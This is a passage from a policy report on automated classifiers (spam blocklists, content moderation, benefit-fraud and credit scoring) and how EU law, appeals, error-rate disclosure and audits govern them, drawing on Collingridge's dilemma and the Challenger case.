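An operator calling an error a glitch is also weak evidence, because some errors are glitches. Facebook's removal of coronavirus news very probably was one. AOL never explained the fault that blocked its critics' mail in 2006. Better evidence is whether the operator publishes the cause and whether the same error returns, but both take time to learn.

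Appeals were an early sign of the change at MAPS. According to the class notes, Vixie had not designed the list to grow, and he needed volunteers and money to follow up all the complaints he received. By 1999 three full-time staff and five volunteers were adding about 80 spammers a week and removing about 40. In later cases appeal numbers were easy to misread, because most people MiDAS accused never appealed and Facebook offered fewer appeals in 2020.

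Exemptions and paid ways around a system appear where the affected people have influence or money. ORBS's subscribers exempted MIT, and presidential campaigns in Brazil were promised human review within two hours. No source reports anything similar for parents whom Google reported to the police, people refused a bank account, or benefit claimants, though these people lost accounts, savings and in some cases homes. So a lack of lobbying or special treatment doesn't mean that a system does little harm.

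A trade in getting past classifiers is a sign of higher stakes when its customers are honest. Evasion alone is weak evidence, because every adversarial classifier has opponents. In 2003 MIT Technology Review quoted Microsoft's David Heckerman as saying that his team was already "up five levels of prediction" in anticipating spammers' moves. Habeas was selling legitimate senders a way past spam filters by 2003, and Goodmail was doing so by 2006, but AOL had already returned Harvard's admission letters in 2001. For poor people shut out of banking, the equivalent trade was cheque cashing, which charged them fees but did not help them get a bank account.

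AI companies have granted exemptions unusually early, before any documented serious error. They also publish the conditions for exemption, which ORBS's subscribers never did. But the exemptions may reduce complaints in a similar way. An established security firm that gains access has less reason to object to the classifier, and it could have described the classifier's mistakes better than most.

### Why early knowledge and easy control rarely coincide

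In 1980, the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that people can control a technology most easily when it is new, but cannot yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

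*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why the effects of new technologies are hard to know early. The technologies are still changing, and their effects emerge only as people deploy them widely and build other activities around them. The four-line rule that Eric Ziegast wrote in October 1997 fits this pattern. Anyone could have rewritten it that afternoon, when it had few users. Less than three years later, a company told a court that up to 20,000 providers might act on the list.

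Classifiers fit the second half of the dilemma less well, because the software stays easy to change. Michigan's director switched off automatic fraud findings in 2015, and Meta raised its thresholds in 2025. Capital One agreed to stop using part of a file without anyone deleting it. But the organisation around the software becomes hard to change. Meta had replaced reviewers with language models, and the Dutch benefits department had promised to recover €25 million a year.

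The first half of the dilemma, that social effects are hard to predict, doesn't excuse Michigan either, because the state could have checked early findings by hand without predicting them. It is a better excuse for people who designed spam filters in 1997, who could hardly have tested for a hurricane warning that failed to arrive in 2005.

Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his other ideas. He thought people could keep a technology correctable, partly by keeping several options open. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units. This supports part of Post's defence of blocklists, since a provider could switch lists in a day. It also explains why the concentration of mailboxes at AOL and later Gmail mattered more than the quality of any one filter.

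### How errors come to seem normal

The dilemma explains why people know too little at the start, but not why they carry on after errors appear. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this at NASA after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in a booster rocket. Engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at lift-off.

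Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that Vaughan found people who had followed NASA's procedures, not the "amoral, calculating managers" she had expected. Earlier flights had come back with damaged seals, engineers had tried repairs such as heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle had kept returning. NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which departures from a standard gradually become ordinary practice.

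Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the warnings lost their force. A flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, which persuaded engineers that they had solved the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected a repeat. Others happened so often that engineers took them as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

Each pattern also appeared with the classifiers. When companies exempted MIT from ORBS, the complaint went away and the list appeared to work. Facebook treated its removal of the breast cancer post as a single error that it had fixed, and asked the Oversight Board to drop the case. In Michigan, undelivered letters became routine, and the agency kept taking Kristen Mendyk's money.

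Vaughan also found what she called structural secrecy, which did not require anyone to hide anything. Everyone at NASA knew about the seals, but senior officials relied on the project engineers' assessment of the danger. NASA's internal safety office depended on the agency for money and could not run its own tests. Outsiders judging Meta's filters similarly depend on Meta's own samples. Pressure to meet a launch schedule added to the problem at NASA, as the recovery target did in the Netherlands.

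The comparison with NASA fails in two ways. NASA had a standard that the seals did not meet, whereas few of the classifier operators had written down how many wrongful decisions they would tolerate. Without such a limit, an operator's wrongful decisions can increase greatly before it notices any deviance. NASA's engineers could also examine the seals after a flight, but a refused payment or a deleted video usually leaves nothing to examine, so an operator may never see the errors it would have had to explain away.

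### Cases chosen because they went wrong

All these cases are in this report because somebody complained, sued or investigated, so a sign they share might be equally common in systems that have never hurt anyone. Hash matching suggests that this is true of some signs. Companies have passed its results to outside authorities for years, yet Google's reviewers caught the rare false matches that appear in the company's European figures.

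Suppose 1,000 organisations each run a classifier, and 20 of the classifiers will eventually do serious harm. Suppose also that 17 of those 20, roughly the proportion in the table above, do not let the affected person override anything, and that the same is true of 200 of the 980 harmless ones.

| | Will do serious harm | Harmless | Share that will do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 17 | 200 | 7.8% |
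| Override available | 3 | 780 | 0.4% |

The figure of 200 is a guess, because nobody has counted. With these numbers, systems with the sign are about 20 times as likely to do harm as the rest, yet the sign would still be wrong about 12 times out of 13. That is enough to justify checking 100 decisions by hand, which takes little work, but not shutting a system down.

Paul Graham's spam filter, which each user trained on their own mail, is a useful comparison with AOL's. It faced the same spammers and the same padding, but the user decided what counted as spam and could look in the spam folder and correct the program. No other institution saw the result. The user could also let a friend's mail through without asking anyone, so a sender did not have to be MIT to get an exemption.

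Nobody reports that such a filter became a gatekeeper, although AOL and Microsoft adopted its formula for millions of mailboxes. The difference therefore lay in who controlled the filter and who depended on it. The evidence is limited, because nobody followed a large group of these users for years. Someone whose job application landed in Graham's spam folder would have had no appeal either. But that mistake would have kept the application from only one reader, while a mistake in a shared filter can block a sender's mail to a third of the people it is trying to reach, as AOL's share of Harvard's applicants shows.

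### Whether the signs are clear only in hindsight

Post opened his reply to Lessig with Kierkegaard's remark that we live life forward and understand it only backward. Vaughan's evidence gives this some support. She writes that the damaged seals were not, at the time, "the signals of danger they seemed in retrospect", because every flight had problems of some kind.

In August 2017, YouTube announced how many extremist videos its software had found before any person flagged them. YouTube plainly took this as good news. Readers who know that YouTube also removed archives of footage from the Syrian war now see the announcement as a warning that few people had looked at the videos first.

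In some cases, though, people recorded objections before the harm occurred. Lessig's column about spam vigilantes dates from 31 December 1998, before the class heard about MIT's troubles. The Council of State asked for a hardship clause in Dutch benefit law in 2004, nine years before the risk model was introduced. A lawyer at the Michigan agency recommended against using the logic trees to find fraud. No comparable early warning is on record for YouTube's extremism classifier or Google's photo classifier.

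People tend to forget the warnings that turned out to be wrong. Vixie expected the blocklists to merge, and Post, who doubted it, was mostly right. So a few accurate predictions don't show that anyone could have recognized them as accurate at the time. A question such as "can the recipient turn this off?" is safer because it requires no prediction, and someone could have answered it correctly in 1997, whatever they thought of spam.

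### When change is the normal condition

Kornweitz objects to the idea of watching for function creep because he thinks it is how any algorithmic system operates. He argues that calling a new use "creep" treats routine behaviour as an exception and implies that the original purpose was harmless and that the designers had the system under control.

He supports this with a case that would be hard to classify under Koops's definition of creep, which requires a change in what a system does. The United Nations World Food Programme, which keeps biometric records of people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to intelligence agencies. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to the United States. Palantir had no access to the personal data, according to the programme, and the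 software had not changed, but the workers were in danger because of what others might believe the system could do.

None of the eight signs would have revealed that. The closest is other institutions acting on the output, but in Syria there was no output. Anyone using the list would also have to ask who could plausibly gain access to the data, and who would be afraid if they did.

Kornweitz is also right that change alone is a poor warning. HNC was selling a money-laundering version of Falcon nine years after the card version, and that need not be sinister. The signs are useful only if they distinguish changes that take power away from the affected person from those that don't. His claim about "any" system seems too strong, because Graham's filter kept its original purpose. But it did so because only its user could repurpose it, which is close to Kornweitz's own point about power.

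He proposes that people deliberately look for creep to find out where a system fails and for whom. His example is a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that scored patients' health risks. They used its data for something the designers had not intended and found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. The software measured need by the cost of past care, and less money had been spent on Black patients. It did not use race, so inspecting its inputs would not have revealed the problem.

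His objection applies most directly to the welfare cases. MiDAS and the Dutch model did roughly what their agencies had bought them to do, so they don't fit the word "creep", which suggests that a harmless system went astray. Claimants could not override MiDAS, and tax authorities acted on its findings under the original procedure. The signs do not reveal a change in systems like these, so an agency has to treat them as questions to answer before it switches the system on.

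## How governance has responded and what it should do

An agency that buys a fraud detector knows its purpose before installation, but the engineers who started a blocklist in 1997 did not expect it to become a gatekeeper. A law meant to cover both kinds of system can apply based on the purpose the maker declares or the system's effect on the people it screens. The European Union has laws of both types, and they treat some of the same systems very differently.

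### Rules that follow the declared purpose

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, puts strict duties on those it calls high-risk, and leaves most others alone. *Risk levels*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters as an example of systems that are "largely unregulated" because they pose no significant risk to individuals or society. That is fair for recipients who can open the spam folder, but it overlooks the risk to senders.

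The strict duties apply mainly to a closed list of uses in eight areas, such as employment, law enforcement and essential services. Whether a system falls under the list depends on its "intended purpose", the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Providers assess this themselves before the system goes on the market, and national authorities supervise them. None of the listed uses clearly covers email filters, the moderation of posts, a company's scanning of its users' photos or the safety classifiers on AI models.

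The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, classifies systems that flag benefit applications for signs of fraud as high-risk. This holds even if a caseworker takes over every flagged file, because the flag alone can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The Commission adds that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the Act's high-risk list. This reading would cover the Dutch risk model and Amsterdam's Smart Check. MiDAS might escape, because the Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and MiDAS followed rules written by people.

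Credit scoring is also on the list, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. Fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, and software that looks for money laundering does not qualify. The second limit changes little, because such software is outside the credit category anyway unless it also helps to judge whether someone can repay.

The exception is wide in another respect, because a fraud tool stays outside the category even if a bank uses its output to assess a borrower. If a bank's lending decisions relied partly on software that spots forged payslips, an applicant rejected because a genuine payslip looked forged would have less protection than one rejected for a poor repayment record. But the Commission also wants authorities to treat linked systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person,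 which might bring the combined system back into the category.

The Act covers some function creep, because anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it falls on the high-risk list takes on the provider's duties. But a system can become far more harmful without changing its purpose. The imaginary bank in the first section used its score for fraud detection throughout, so none of the steps that turned the score into a gatekeeper would make it high-risk. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses to it, but that helps only after a whole category of systems has become a problem.

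### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

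A system already in use when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Tying the exemption to design is a weakness for classifiers in particular, because a bank or agency can start acting automatically on a score that staff used to review without changing the design of the model that produces it.

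The Commission's guidelines are still a draft. Consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software. The final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

### Rules that follow the effect

According to the law firm TLT, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented or the law allows it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that this is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

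For years, a division of labour seemed to keep credit scoring outside the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay and passed the score to banks. When a bank refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ, SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. The bank could say that an employee had decided, so by these accounts nobody had made an automated decision about her.

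In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The Verfassungsblog (2023) lists the three conditions the court applied: a decision about an individual, taken solely by automated means, with a legal or similarly serious effect. The dispute was over whether a score could be a decision at all. The court relied on the German judges' finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports.

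Whether a score legally counts as a decision therefore depends on what its recipients do with it. If one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score and another refuses 55, the score is probably a decision at the first bank but probably not at the second. The court gave no percentage, and the banks hold the refusal rates needed to settle the question. The table applies both approaches to the kinds of system described so far, as if each operated in the EU. The right-hand column is a prediction, since courts have not ruled on most of these uses.

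| System | AI Act, by declared purpose | Article 22, by effect |
|---|---|---|
| Email blocklist | Minimal risk | Unlikely, because a listing usually concerns a server and the GDPR protects people |
| Gmail's spam filter | Minimal risk | Unlikely, because the message is still in the folder |
| Moderation of posts | Not on the list | Possible when someone loses an account they earn a living from |
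| Photo scanning | Not on the list | Possible if the human check is a formality |
| Card fraud score | Outside the credit category | Possible when a refusal does serious harm |
| Account screening | High-risk if AI judges whether the applicant will pay | Likely if banks nearly always follow the report |
| Benefit fraud flag | High-risk | Likely if officials nearly always follow the flag |
| AI safety classifier | Not on the list | Unlikely for most users |

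An effect-based rule can cover a system that nobody thought dangerous when they built it, but only after somebody has suffered the effect, found the cause and complained. Purpose-based rules apply before the first decision, which is when Michigan's system could have been stopped. The EU is right to have both. The gap that most needs closing is in how the rules cover classifiers whose consequences grow while their purpose stays the same.

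### The Digital Services Act in use

Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required online platforms in the EU to give a statement of reasons to anyone whose post or account they restrict. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so the DSA does not need to classify the software. Users can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to a certified outside body. People whose reports a platform rejected can do the same.

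| Route | Period | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own complaint systems | Two years from February 2024 | 165 million | 30% reversed |
| Outside bodies, on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | January to June 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52% of closed cases overturned |
| Appeals Centre Europe alone | April 2025 to March 2026 | More than 24,000 received, about 10,300 decided | 59% overturned where it saw the content |

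The figures in the first two rows come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), and those in the third from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The Commission also found that platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in early 2025 under their own terms, so most disputes are about company rules rather than law. None of these percentages is an error rate, because people choose which decisions to challenge. Still, 50 million reversals in two years is a lot of correction, and none of it would have reached people who had no way to complain.

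The 59% makes the outside bodies look more effective than they are. Appeals Centre Europe could examine the disputed content in only 2,907 cases. In another 7,378, the platform sent nothing within 30 days, so the centre decided for the user by default. These default decisions involve no review, and platforms can ignore them because the outside bodies' rulings aren't binding. People who had lost whole accounts fared worst, with the centre reviewing fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 disputes they brought within its remit.

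Platforms differ widely in how they respond to dispute bodies. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the outcome matched the ruling in nearly 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of Meta's. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, the dispute body that collected these figures, so they have an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more. YouTube at first sent Appeals Centre Europe no content and said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia. YouTube has since begun to send some.

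Appeals Centre Europe also does not accept disputes about child sexual abuse material. A parent in Mark's position, or one of the people Instagram wrongly banned under its child abuse rules, could not use it, even though they face the most serious accusation a platform makes.

### Reclassifying a system when it changes

Lawmakers could close the gap in the AI Act by requiring a new assessment after certain changes, whatever the system's declared purpose. The best triggers are when the affected person loses the power to override the result or when another organisation starts to act on it. These changes usually came before serious harm, and anyone can check for them without making a prediction.

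The cost of a trigger depends on the requirements it imposes. The European Commission estimates that high-risk status costs €23,850 to €40,400 for certain systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). In the last section's invented population of 1,000 classifiers, 217 lacked an override, and 17 of those would go on to do serious harm. Putting all 217 through the full high-risk procedure would cost between €5.2 million and €8.8 million, and 200 of the operators would be paying for classifiers that would not go on to do serious harm.

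A cheaper first step is to have someone independent check 100 recent decisions at each of the 217. At 15 minutes per decision, that is about 5,400 hours, or just over three people's work for a year. Only the systems that failed would go on to the full procedure. Even the cost of the full procedure compares well with the $20 million Michigan paid to settle one lawsuit, but the operators who paid for it would not be the ones who saved money, so businesses would have good reason to prefer the cheaper check.

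### Publishing error rates

Most published figures count what a system did. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* shows how little these counts reveal about accuracy. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta's software had probably begun to remove more innocent posts, but outsiders couldn't tell how many because most people don't appeal. In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook recommended that it publish direct measures of accuracy. Davy, who used to work in trust and safety, says companies already calculate these measures internally.

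The EU now requires them for automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in the new standard format, which cover the second half of 2025. The last column gives recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the software caught.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
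| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

By these figures, YouTube's software caught three rule-breaking items in every 2,000 and was 99% accurate. If all three numbers come from the same sample, about 1.1% of the items broke the rules, and a program that flagged nothing would have been just as accurate. YouTube may have made a mistake or counted something unusual.

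Instagram's 97% is also hard to reconcile with Meta's worldwide figure of above 87% for July to September 2025. The European figure covers only automated moderation, so both may be correct, but outsiders cannot check. Facebook and Instagram did report results for all 24 official EU languages, which partly addresses the complaint that Meta's systems do badly outside English. LinkedIn covered 22 languages and X covered seven.

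Precision takes little work to measure. A random sample of 400 flagged items estimates it to within about five percentage points, and checking them takes 100 hours at 15 minutes each. Recall takes much more work, because reviewers have to search everything the system let through for bad items. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, finding 100 frauds by hand means checking about 100,000 payments. Card issuers avoid this work because cardholders report the fraud themselves, but no victim reports money laundering. A law that required every operator to measure precision, and to measure recall only where practical, would get most of the benefit for a small part of the work.

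### Notice, and a person who can reverse the decision

The European complaint figures are the best evidence that notifying users works, since users can't challenge a decision they don't know about. They also allow a rough estimate of the cost of human review. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 165 million complaints, the work would take 5.5 million hours over two years, or about 1,600 full-time reviewers across all the platforms. That is a real expense, but companies of this size can afford it.

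A right of review is useful only if the reviewer can see the evidence, hear the affected person's explanation and decide that the rule gave the wrong result. Michigan's investigators could not reach a different answer from the software because they had to apply the same rules. American bank applicants get notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but the person who handles a dispute can correct only the facts in the file.

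Reviews also need to be fast. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which may be acceptable for a holiday photo but is useless for a post about a protest next week. Review should come before an account is frozen or a benefit is stopped, and people should still get their money in the meantime. Some fraudsters would draw money for a few weeks longer, a cost that HMRC has accepted for child benefit.

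### Limits on passing scores on

The SCHUFA case shows why reusing scores needs its own rule. A bank that receives a score from outside may know little about how often such scores are wrong, and the scoring agency never meets the applicant. Capital One agreed with New York to use ChexSystems only to detect past fraud, which is evidence that a narrow limit can work.

A sensible rule would let organisations share suspicions of fraud to stop fraud, but require a separate justification for any other use. It would also require that when a bank clears a customer, every institution that received the suspicion is told it was wrong. The people whom Instagram wrongly accused of child abuse offences currently have no assurance that everyone who received the accusation will be told it was false.

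A thief caught by one bank can go to the next, and sharing warnings stops that quickly. A limit that made banks afraid to warn each other would raise fraud losses, which honest customers also bear. The rule should therefore restrict how recipients use a warning and leave banks free to send it. Keeping a record of recipients is a small expense for a company whose business is sending reports, but it would be much harder for the operator of a blocklist that anyone can query.

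### Outside audit

The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. KPMG (2026) found that audit results were steadily improving, but moderation and transparency reporting were still difficult. KPMG is an audit firm, and firms that depend on platforms' fees have reason to be lenient with them.

Trujillo and colleagues did some of an auditor's work using only public data. They compared platforms' periodic moderation reports with a public database that received 630 million statements of reasons from eight platforms in six months. The figures should agree, but YouTube reported about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative, while the database held 170,000. LinkedIn reported 4 million, while the database held 150,000. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their database entries as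 fully automated. X said it made nearly all of the decisions it entered without automation and on the day the posts appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

These checks can reveal contradictions but not whether a removal was right, because the database doesn't contain the posts. To judge that, an auditor has to draw the sample, see the content and choose who labels it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority had that sort of access when it discovered that the benefits model scored people by citizenship, which parents could not have learned from their letters. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since strangers would read posts, messages and benefit files. A public authority bound by secrecy can do the audit with a few hundred cases rather than millions.

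### The power to switch a system off

Under the AI Act, authorities can order a provider to withdraw an AI system from the market or recall it. An authority in Michigan that had used such a power promptly could have spared claimants almost two years of automatic fraud findings.

When a system has active opponents, shutting it down completely can be worse than its errors, as ORBZ's subscribers found in 2002. A better power is to remove the automatic consequence and leave the detector running. The imaginary bank had 5,795 alarms for every million payments, 800 of them real. At the earlier figures of $200 lost per fraud and $2 per text, turning the system off would cost $160,000 in fraud, while texting everyone it flagged would cost $11,590. Honest customers would confirm their payments and carry on.

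Operators should agree on an error limit before they start using a system, because they often get used to its errors once it is running. A rule might stop automatic penalties whenever 20 or more of 100 randomly chosen findings turn out to be wrong. A system that was wrong 10% of the time would fail this check about once in 500 times, and one that was wrong 30% of the time would fail it about 99 times in 100. MiDAS, which was wrong 85% of the time, would almost certainly have failed. The limit has to suit the consequence of an error, and an alarm that only sends a text message can acceptably be wrong most of the time.

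### Whether disclosure helps abusers

Operators object that most of these proposals would teach opponents how to get through. The objection is strong for a classifier's features, weights and threshold, which the adversary exploits in Dalvi and colleagues' game, but none of the six responses requires publishing them. An auditor may need to see them, under the same duty of secrecy as the operator's engineers.

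Error rates reveal far less. A spammer who learns that 4% of a platform's removals are mistaken still doesn't know which words to change. Recall is a partial exception, because offenders can infer from a published figure of 52% that about half of what they post will get past the software, and they can use a breakdown by language to choose which language to post in. This is a reason to publish precision in detail but give detailed recall figures only to regulators. Hiding recall altogether would protect the operator more than the public, because a low published figure gives the operator a reason to improve.

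It is hard to give reasons for individual decisions without helping people evade the system. A message such as "We stopped this payment because it went to a new payee from a phone you have not used before" lets an honest customer respond. It also gives a thief two hints, though thieves already suspect both. Adding that the limit was £500 would help the thief a great deal and the customer very little. The operator can therefore disclose the facts it relied on and keep the threshold and weights secret. The risk of disclosure also depends on how many attempts an opponent gets, so secrecy was harder to justify for SyRI than it is for a spam filter.

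European law already partly makes this distinction. The DSA doesn't require a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial material sent in bulk. But platforms decide what counts as such material, often using software, so a person whose post is wrongly flagged as spam may also lose the right to an explanation. Facebook made this kind of mistake in 2020, when it removed coronavirus news as spam. Letting anyone who complains ask for reasons would fix the problem, because spammers seldom dispute the removal of a single post.

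### Political pressure on filters

Governments can distort filters too, most quietly by punishing only one kind of error. The cut-off rule for card payments, $C/(L+C)$, also applies to content moderation. Suppose a platform loses €1 ($C$) when it wrongly removes a post and €4 ($L$) when it leaves an illegal one up. It should remove posts with more than a 20% chance of being illegal. If a new law adds an expected fine of €15 for each illegal post the platform misses, the cut-off falls to 1/20, or 5%. The platform then removes posts just above the cut-off, even though 19 out of 20 of them are legal.

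Electron Libre argues that this is happening, and that automatic moderation has become stricter since the DSA took effect. The Commission responds to charges of censorship by pointing to reversals. In the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta and won 35% of the time, according to PPC Land. These reversals are compatible with stricter moderation, since a stricter filter makes more mistakes to reverse. The outside dispute bodies are supposed to discourage excessive removal, because platforms bear their costs. But Appeals Centre Europe received only 12,400 eligible disputes in a year, while eight platforms recorded 630 million decisions in six months. That is roughly one dispute per 100,000 decisions, far too few to affect where a company sets its threshold.

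The 2026 regulation adds to this pressure. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and makers of general image tools can comply by using safeguards such as content filters. The ban is justified, but its explanation sets no limit on the harmless requests those filters may refuse.

In the United States, the pressure has come from the other side, through the FTC chairman's letter to Google about Republican mail and the executive order on debanking. Meta announced its looser rules and filters thirteen days before President Trump took office. An official who can demand that a filter treat one party's mail better can easily do real damage while claiming to remove bias, because nobody outside Google can show whether the claim is true.

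Duties that apply equally to everyone are safer than orders that dictate results. A requirement to publish precision figures, explain decisions and review complaints doesn't oblige an official to judge any particular message, and it can leave intact the American immunity for good-faith filtering. The power to stop automatic penalties is the most open to abuse, so officials should be able to use it only when the measured error rate exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, the sample is published and a court can review the order.

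An experiment could also settle the dispute over Gmail. Google could borrow a method from Facebook's engineers and deliver a random 1% of filtered campaign mail to the inbox, then count how many recipients report it as spam. If the Republican mail in the sample drew no more complaints per message than the campaign mail Gmail normally delivers, Gmail has been filtering out messages that people wanted. If it drew many more, the committees should clean up their lists. Some people would receive appeals they didn't want, and an outside auditor would have to draw the sample, because neither party would trust Google to do it.
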